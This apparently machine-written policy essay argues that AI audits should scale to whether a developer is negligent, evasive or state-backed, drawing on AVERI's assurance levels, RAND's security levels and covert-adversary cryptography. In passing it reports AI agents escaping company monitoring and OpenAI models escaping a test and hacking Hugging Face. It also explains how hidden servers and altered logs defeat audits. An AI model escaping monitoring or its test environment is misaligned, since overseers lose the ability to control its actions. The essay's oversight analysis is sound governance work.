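# Scaling AI Oversight to the Developer's Likely Conduct: Negligent, Evasive and State-Backed Developers

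## What does it mean to scale oversight to the developer rather than the model?

Governments and independent experts check the companies that build advanced AI by reading safety documents, testing models, interviewing staff and, in a few recent cases, working on a company's premises for some weeks. Nearly all existing rules base the amount of checking on the model or the size of the business, so more computing power, capability or revenue brings more duties. The amount could instead depend on the developer's likely conduct, meaning how far the developer would go, and could go, to defeat a check. Computer security, financial enforcement and nuclear inspection have long worked partly in this way, but AI regulation has very little experience of it.

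To see why the choice matters, suppose that three developers hold copies of the same model, which is good at breaking into other people's computers. The first is a careless firm that rushed its tests, lost some of the results and failed to notice that an engineer had left a safety filter switched off. The second tested its copy properly but moved the worst results to a server that it keeps secret from outsiders. The third is a laboratory protected by a government, which supplies its chips, can refuse entry to inspectors and can shield it from fines. The same audit team spends three weeks with each developer. The team can query the model through its ordinary software interface, read documents that the developer has chosen and interview a few staff.

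At the careless firm, the auditors' three weeks are probably well spent because nobody is working against them. They can see that results are missing from the folder, the staff answer honestly, and the filter fails when they test it. At the firm that hides results, the firm has made the folder look complete, and the interviewees know which server to leave out. If the auditors report that they found no serious problem, the report is true, but a reader learns very little from it. The auditors may not even know whether the model they queried is the one that customers use. At the state-protected laboratory, they face all these difficulties and others. A second computing site could exist under another ministry's name, and the government could end the visit if the auditors came across it. The auditors' measurements of the model might agree in all three places, but how much anyone can infer from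 them about the developer differs.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a given developer has a serious undisclosed problem, and that a developer without one gets a clean report 98 percent of the time. If a careless developer with a problem gets a clean report 40 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to about 29 percent (0.40 divided by the sum of 0.40 and 0.98). If a developer that hides its problem gets a clean report 95 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to 49 percent, so the reader learns almost nothing from an audit that cost just as much.

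METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from AI, spent three weeks on site at OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article in The Decoder, they found that up to a quarter of the traffic from agents built on the company's recent models escaped monitoring. The auditors' report ran to 61 pages, but OpenAI redacted large parts of it, and the public got a summary. If this second-hand account is right, a short audit found a serious gap at a company that let the auditors in, but that doesn't show what the same audit would find at a company determined to hide such a gap.

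### Assurance, evidence and the three classes

*Assurance* means justified confidence, based on independently checked evidence, that a developer's claims about safety and security are true. One way to get it is an *audit*, in which a qualified outsider systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims.

*Evidence* here means anything that would probably look different if the claim were false, so the same document can be good evidence about one developer and worthless about another. For example, a signed statement that no other large training runs took place is some evidence if the firm might have forgotten one, because people tend to check before they sign. The statement is worthless if the firm has hidden a run, because it would sign anyway.

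An *adversary class* is an assumption about how far a developer is willing and able to go to defeat a check. A *negligent developer* breaks rules through carelessness, haste or poor process and does not plan to hide it. An *evasive developer* is a firm that studies the checks and conceals violations when it expects to gain from doing so. A *state-backed developer* is run, funded or protected by a government, which can supply resources for concealment, refuse access or shield the developer from penalties. These classes are assumptions for designing checks, not judgments about any named company or country. An auditor can ask whether an audit would have caught a dishonest company without believing that the company is dishonest. Real developers can fit more than one class. For example, a state laboratory may break rules only through carelessness.

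Each class of developer combines resources, incentives and willingness to deceive, but a developer can have one without the others. Resources are the money, staff, spare chips and legal cover that a developer could use for concealment. Incentives are what it stands to gain from a violation, weighed against what it would lose if caught. Willingness is whether the people in charge would lie for that gain. A rich company in a close race with its rivals has ample resources and strong incentives, but its managers may still refuse to deceive anyone. A failing start-up may be ready to lie but have no spare chips for a hidden training run. A government laboratory may have enormous resources but little reason to cheat, if its government signed an agreement because it wanted the agreement to last.

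An overseer can roughly estimate a developer's resources from outside and can change its incentives by raising penalties. But there is little evidence of a developer's willingness to hide things until something has already come to light. It is therefore easier to start by asking what the developer could hide and what it would gain by hiding it than by asking whether it is honest.

### What present rules scale to

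The most common metric in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure.

Among developers of general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer persuades the European Commission that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of business users. Developers may choose to sign the accompanying Code of Practice, which is a guide to compliance. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that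 the Code requires developers of systemic-risk models to give external evaluators free access for testing, and that some readers take this to imply a need for independent auditors.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue threshold. The text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the large ones must also publish and follow a framework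 for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Capability first matters in these frameworks, where each large developer defines for itself which capabilities it would treat as dangerous.

New York eventually adopted the same thresholds as California. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered developers based on the cost of their compute. Hochul and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace this test with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, states the 10^26-operation and revenue thresholds in nearly the same words as California's law. Hochul signed the final version on March 27,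 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

California's rules are still changing. After its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed another batch of AI bills, some of them on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). According to de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the audit bills set up a certification scheme for auditors, with a working registry due by January 2029, but do not yet require an audit of any model. Which companies the state should cover is also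 unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, treats this as one of the design choices California makes at the start of implementation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

None of these triggers depends on what a developer is likely to do when an auditor arrives. The American laws consider conduct only after the fact. Both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer's honesty therefore affects whether it is penalized, but not how closely it is examined in the first place. Developers also do much of the work that the triggers require themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading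 companies had published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

These laws fit state-backed developers worst. A laboratory funded by government grants and given free chips might train a model far above 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing, and the $500 million test could then leave it with the lighter duties. New York's definition of a "person" lists companies, individuals and "any other nongovernmental organization", so on a plain reading a government's own laboratory falls outside the Act, and a ministry that controls a company would not count as its affiliate. One provision of the New York law does address who owns the developer. It requires each large frontier developer to file a statement of ownership, which for a privately held company must name everyone with a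 stake of 5 percent or more. An official could learn from that filing that a foreign state holds a share, but the conditions that trigger the Act's duties would stay the same.

There is still a good case for triggers based on compute and revenue. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue meet those criteria tolerably well, while a forecast of someone's honesty meets them badly. The model's power also matters because an honest company with a dangerous model can do far more damage than a deceitful company with a weak one. That power should therefore still determine whether a developer needs checking, and assumptions about the developer's conduct should determine what kind of evidence the checkers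 accept.

### The proposal to regulate companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds have argued for moving the trigger for oversight from the model to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. They start from SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. That number was a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research tied it to danger.

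In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from spending more computing time on each answer. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold, yet it beat many leading models at coding. If capability can come from computing power used after training, or from methods that need less of it, training compute becomes an increasingly poor guide to capability.

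Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run crashes and has to restart from an earlier point. They also ask whether a new model trained below the threshold should count if a covered model discovered its more efficient design. Regulators could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a company would have reason to choose the interpretation that kept its models just below the threshold. Officials would then have reason to investigate its training practices, which would burden both sides without a matching gain in safety. The question about models that help design other models has become less hypothetical since 2025. Ziosi and colleagues list AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges California will have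 to respond to.

Besides these measurement problems, a more basic reason to look at the company is that many risks arise across the company rather than in any one model. For instance, a developer has to protect its research secrets and watch for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as institutions, partly because their products change too fast for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest a trigger for regulation such as a developer's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. They expect only about five to ten American firms to be at the frontier, and they leave open what duties the trigger should bring.

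This is a real step towards scaling oversight to the developer. Carelessness and deceit are habits of organisations, and a law that covers only models gives an overseer no natural place to consider them. But a spending trigger sorts developers by size. The careless firm and the concealing firm from the opening example have equal budgets, so they would come under the same regime and could get the same three-week audit. A laboratory that gets free chips from a ministry might not show the spending at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that firms will game the trigger by staying under the spending threshold, but an evasive firm well above it can still game the checks.

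### The AI Assurance Levels

The closest existing thing to a scale built around deception comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as something like a think tank that aims to make auditing possible, not as an auditor itself. Fortune reported that a research paper accompanied the launch and set out a plan for auditing frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable systems. The plan calls for auditing the whole company, a choice Brundage defended in a conversation with Lawfare. An auditor who assesses a company's flagship model correctly can still misjudge the company if a riskier version is running on its internal network.

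The plan centers on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit deserves and what kinds of error or deception the audit could have missed.

| Level | Name | Typical length | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 | Moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
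| AAL-3 | High assurance | Several years, ongoing | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The important break falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3, and it follows the distinction financial auditors make between error, which is unintentional misstatement, and fraud, which is intentional deception. Auditors at AAL-1 rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they gather more direct evidence, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled resemble the rest. Audits at these two levels can catch carelessness but will often miss deliberate deception. At AAL-3 auditors can examine a model's internals as well as its outputs (white-box access), and they should detect most concealment. Even so, the designers concede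 that a party who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for that party, and it uses methods drawn partly from arms control to provide confidence that holds up against a well-resourced effort to deceive.

The prices are rough guesses, and the designers consider them very uncertain. A later figure suggests that the lower ones may be too low for work that involves reading many records. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, its staff used AI models to help read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them enormous. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of those models at roughly $400,000. That investigation covered a single incident and was not an audit at any AAL, but the same sum would use up most of an AAL-1 budget before salaries. The audit prices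 are still small relative to the revenue of the companies in question. A firm at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on a $5 million audit.

By December 2026 the readiness forecasts had come true only in part. The mid-2026 date for AAL-2 had passed with some of the access in place but no common method. In February and March METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's staff could use the companies' most capable internal models and see non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which is more access than AAL-1 requires. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October. But the pilot's assessment window was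 a single month, and it covered only the risk that agents might run without the company's knowledge, whereas AAL-2 takes months and covers company practice more broadly. The forecast also depended on investment in standard methods, and in September Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit.

AAL-3 is further off because it needs auditors who stay for years and may look into anything. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that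 the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. By early 2027, now only weeks away, the most one could expect is the start of an engagement that might grow into AAL-3.

The tools for AAL-4 are still being researched. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to a developer's models or infrastructure.

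The designers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced part of that range, which could, for example, mean companies that within the past year produced a system less than three months behind the leaders of the time. They add that higher levels may suit the risks that people worry about most, or situations in which companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and that AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. These remarks point towards basing the level on a developer's likely conduct, but the designers do not turn them into a rule for assigning levels.

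The scale is therefore an odd fit for its use, because its levels differ largely in how much deception an auditor can rule out, while a developer's place on it depends mainly on how capable its systems are. This is defensible, since capability raises the stakes, higher stakes justify paying for more certainty, and the temptation to cheat is probably greatest among the leading developers. But the developers closest to the frontier are not always the ones most ready to deceive. Under the illustrative cut-off, a developer that has stayed five months behind the leaders would get the floor recommendation of AAL-1, even if it had a secret training run and a government to protect it. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them at face value.

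## How do security engineers describe an adversary?

Before security engineers design a safeguard, they write a *threat model*, a statement of their assumptions about who might attack or cheat. It describes what resources the adversary has, what access it starts with, what it is trying to get and how much it minds being caught. An auditor who takes a company at its word is also making an assumption about that company, but usually doesn't write it down.

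A different answer to any of these questions can make a good safeguard useless. Suppose an AI company keeps a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on a server that opens only when two employees approve. A hacker with one stolen password can't get in, but two employees who have agreed to steal the weights can, without hacking anything or spending money. A limit on how fast data can leave the building slows the theft of a leading model's weights, which run to terabytes, but does nothing to stop a thief who wants to know how the company trained the model, since such insights can leak in a conversation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). An alarm that would deter an employee with a career to lose may not deter a foreign intelligence officer who will soon leave the country.

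Calling something "secure" therefore means little without naming the adversary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make their advice conditional, listing the measures an organisation would probably need to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. An audit report could similarly state that the auditors would probably have found a secret training run if the developer had no second data centre and no help from a government.

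### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

The best-known scheme of this kind in AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. The categories apply to operations, not attackers, so the same government could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The table gives the upper end of each category, using the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

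| Category | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to sensitive systems |
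| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

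Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL2 most opportunistic professionals, one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

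To decide what each level requires, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. For each method, experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely an operation in each category was to succeed against an average technology company. The scores reflected both whether the attackers could carry out the attack and whether they would be willing to, given the costs and risks. As a starting rule, the researchers then placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it blocks had scored above 1. Eight of the methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never think about them. The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

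The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could do much to hinder an OC5 operation. The record of past attacks doesn't settle the disagreement, because most advanced attacks go undiscovered for years and many never become public. RAND warns that a count of known attacks would therefore understate what states can do. Estimates of AI developers' dishonesty that rely on known cases have the same bias.

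In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being, and the leading developers are still well short of it. On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same Financial Times report placed them below SL3. Anthropic's documents are consistent with either account. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, but expressly excludes sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company. Its August report adds that no frontier developer can yet stop nation-state attackers, according to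 a summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

A company can also fall behind without weakening any of its defences, so a security level needs to specify a date as well as an adversary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's security team concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because its Mythos model had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

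### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators write a single threat model, called a *design basis threat*, and require operators to be able to defeat the attackers it describes. For American power reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules describe attackers who are well trained, dedicated and willing to kill or be killed. They may attack through several entry points at once, with automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from someone inside. The rules also cover vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission withholds some details, such as the number of attackers. It tests plants with mock assaults by a trained team.

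RAND's scheme lets a company decide which attackers to prepare for, whereas a nuclear operator has to prepare for the ones the regulator describes. An AI regulator could take a similar approach and require, for example, that any audit of a leading developer be able to detect a hidden training run above a stated size, even if the firm has rented outside computing capacity, falsified some records and enlisted two senior managers to help. The regulator would have a good reason to keep some of the numbers secret, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could plan a run just below it.

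The nuclear rules also set an upper limit on the adversary that operators must plan for. American operators do not have to design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defence against armies is the state's job. That division is sensible for a power company, but it leaves out the state-backed developer, the adversary that matters most here. An overseer can't rely on a government to stop a developer it supports.

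### Semi-honest, covert and malicious parties

Cryptographers classify adversaries by their behavior and give little weight to their budgets. The classification comes from *secure multiparty computation*, in which parties who distrust each other compute something jointly without revealing their private data. For example, several firms could find the highest bid in an auction without disclosing the losing bids. A *protocol* specifies the messages each party must send.

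A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, argued that protection against semi-honest parties is too weak for many purposes and that protection against malicious ones is often too inefficient. They defined a *covert* party in between, which may break the protocol in any way to cheat but does not want the others to catch it. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where getting caught brings embarrassment and a damaged reputation.

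Their definition measures the risk of exposure with a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a party follows a strategy that could cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties will detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p. A party that cheats may still get away with it. The definition guarantees only detection, so whether it deters a party depends on what that party has to lose.

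Suppose that cheating brings a gain of G, that it is exposed with probability ε, and that exposure brings a loss of L. If an exposed cheater also gives up the gain, cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. With ε at one half, any penalty larger than the gain removes the incentive. If the cheater keeps the gain even after exposure, cheating is worthwhile when G is greater than εL, so at the same ε the penalty must be more than twice the gain. Aumann and Lindell define these two situations separately, and compare the second, which gives weaker protection, to letting bank robbers keep the money. AI oversight will often be in the second situation, because a developer exposed after a secret training run still has the trained model unless someone can make it delete every copy.

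Covert protection costs more than semi-honest protection. In the standard protocol for two semi-honest parties, devised by Andrew Yao, one party scrambles the whole computation and sends it to the other. In Aumann and Lindell's version the first party sends several scrambled copies. The second opens all but one of them to check that they are correct, then uses the one left over. The sender has to commit to every copy before learning which ones the other will open. With ℓ copies, and with each bit of input split into m pieces to protect it, the deterrence factor is

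ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three copies and three pieces give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten of each give about nine tenths. The traffic for the scrambled computation grows with the number of copies, so these settings need roughly three and ten times as much as Yao's original protocol. Protection against malicious parties needed far more. In the most comparable protocol of the time, traffic grew with a security setting that had to be at least 680 for a reasonable error rate. Cryptographers have since narrowed that gap considerably. A lower deterrence factor can take even fewer resources. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) showed that, where most parties are honest, a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat takes about twice the resources of semi-honest protection.

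### How far the types match the three classes of developer

A semi-honest party, the mildest of the three types, carries out every step correctly but wants something it shouldn't have. Negligent developers don't fit this type, because they want nothing improper and may skip the steps altogether.

An auditor of a negligent developer has to test whether a safety procedure ran at all, as a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August shows. According to ai.rud.is, traffic from outside workers who gave feedback on Anthropic's models ran for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Nothing in the account suggests concealment, and Anthropic's later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. But an auditor who assumed that the filters were running, and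 checked only the record of flags, would have found the absence of flags reassuring.

The evasive developer matches the covert party much better, since both break rules when they expect to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell can prove a minimum chance of detection for their protocol, but nobody can prove that an audit has an even chance of finding a hidden server, and the developer may be able to estimate the odds better than the auditor. The protocol also covers only the messages that pass through it, so it cannot detect an undeclared project that a firm runs on other machines.

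Detection alone may not lead to a penalty either. In the basic covert model, an honest party that catches a cheat can't prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) treats this as a serious practical drawback and builds on earlier work that lets the honest party produce a proof any outsider can check. AI auditors need similar proof, because fines and lost customers depend on convincing a regulator, a court or the public. An auditor who has seen the evidence under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to show it to them.

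A state-backed developer is most like a malicious party when its government will shield it from the consequences, because the threat of exposure then has little effect. But that threat may deter other state-backed developers. Aumann and Lindell counted diplomacy among the settings where covert behaviour is realistic, and a government that wants to preserve an agreement may fear exposure more than a company fears a fine. Refusal is also a bigger problem in an inspection than in cryptography. A well-designed protocol can keep everyone else's data private even if a malicious party stops sending messages, but inspectors can't collect the evidence they need if a government sends them home.

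### When the suspect is also the defender

RAND wrote its security measures for AI companies to use against thieves. The company and the public both want to prevent theft, so there is little reason to doubt the company's logs. An overseer who suspects the developer has to doubt those logs, but the developer still keeps them, runs the servers and employs the witnesses.

Good security can even make the overseer's work harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for measures at their upper levels that divide knowledge so fewer people understand the whole, and that restrict researchers' travel and communication. These are reasonable precautions against spies, but they also leave fewer employees who could notice a concealed project and report it. Secrecy about the defences causes a similar problem. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights. According to ai.rud.is,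 the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. The redactions may well be justified, since attackers could exploit published weaknesses. But an evasive developer could give the same justification, and someone with only the public version couldn't tell whether it was sincere.

In RAND's scheme, the insider most closely resembles a suspected developer. RAND puts a disgruntled employee with little money in the same category as ten professional hackers with $1 million, because the employee's access makes up for the missing resources. A developer's management has far more access than any single employee. It needs no budget to break in, and the staff who would investigate an anomaly may report to the people who caused it. The five categories rank attackers mostly by money and manpower, so a small firm hiding something on its own premises would rank too low. A threat model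 for oversight should therefore start by identifying which records the developer could alter and which ones someone else holds. Money matters more for estimating how much hidden computing capacity the developer could build.

State backing also gives a developer power over the site itself. RAND cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Overseers working in such a country would have to protect their instruments and notes from the same services.

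Some proposals begin to treat the developer's leaders as possible adversaries. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard. A safeguard that a chief executive could not override would also prevent some kinds of deceit by the company, if someone outside could confirm it was switched on. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites. Its strictest option for AI includes in-person inspections, protection for whistleblowers and government teams that try to break into a developer's systems. A break-in test is useful for checking a developer that has spent too little on security, but testers who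 fail to get in learn nothing about what the developer keeps on its systems.

Several of RAND's measures would be more useful to an overseer if someone other than the developer held the results. SL2 calls for a company to track copies of its weights across its network, and SL4 calls for hardware that protects the monitoring logs. An outside body that received those logs directly could notice an unexplained copy of the weights or a week missing from the logs, though only on machines that the developer had connected to the monitoring system.

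## What evidence is enough for a negligent developer?

A negligent developer isn't trying to fool anyone, so an auditor will usually get honest answers, but they may be wrong. A team in a hurry might skip a test, or run it on last month's version of the model. A safety document might describe a filter that engineers have since replaced. A policy might require two people to approve each release when staff have become used to asking only one.

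Favourable selection is harder to notice. Suppose a model ought to fail a safety test but has a 20 percent chance of passing any single run by luck. After each failure, the team looks for a fault in the test, finds something plausible, fixes it and tries again. It stops looking for faults once the model passes. The team has a 67 percent chance of getting a pass to report within five runs, and everyone involved may sincerely believe the result.

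Commercial pressure pushes the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

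### Three lapses and the companies' replies

The best-documented lapse is Anthropic's failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, to run its biological-weapons filters on traffic from outside workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. After finding the gap, Anthropic used its Claude Sonnet 5 model to search everything those people had typed, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Anthropic concluded that there was no worrying misuse based on its staff's reading of those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts.

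Anthropic says the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Its February report had not covered the outside workers' platforms.

The other two cases come from the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher is the source for the companies' replies. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests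 had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which the Midas Project took as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Gallagher calls this evasion, but the facts are also consistent with confusion inside Google about which version the evaluations covered.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

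### What each kind of evidence can catch

The two lower assurance levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, suit errors like these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, with conclusions limited mainly to a particular system. Auditors at AAL-2 rely less on the company's word, but auditors at both levels can use the same six kinds of evidence, all of which require assuming some good faith.

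| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Good faith it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written representations | Steps the firm forgot until someone had to sign for them | Anything the signatory doesn't know | The signatory checks first and answers truthfully |
| Safety documents | Weak arguments, wrong sums, outdated descriptions | Gaps between the document and daily practice | The firm has left out nothing important that it knew |
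| Sampled logs | Common failures in systems that keep logs | Rare failures, and systems that keep no logs | The logs are complete and unaltered |
| Reruns of evaluations | Mistakes, lucky passes, old scores | Dangers the test doesn't measure | The firm supplies the model it really uses |
| Release records | Missing tests, and tests that came after the release | Poor tests done on time | Dates and version names are accurate |
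| Staff interviews | Policies that staff ignore or have never heard of | Problems nobody has noticed | Staff can speak freely |

Written answers are the easiest of these to obtain. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" to fill in. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers raised its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. At AAL-1 an auditor may rely largely on such answers, while an AAL-2 auditor would ask for the record behind each important one. A developer can sign a false answer in good faith. In February 2026, for example, an Anthropic manager could have sincerely signed a statement that the biology filters covered all the company's traffic, although they had never run on the outside workers' platforms.

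Reading a company's safety case closely can reveal gaps in its evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research. It found that the evidence presented there did not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. A staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

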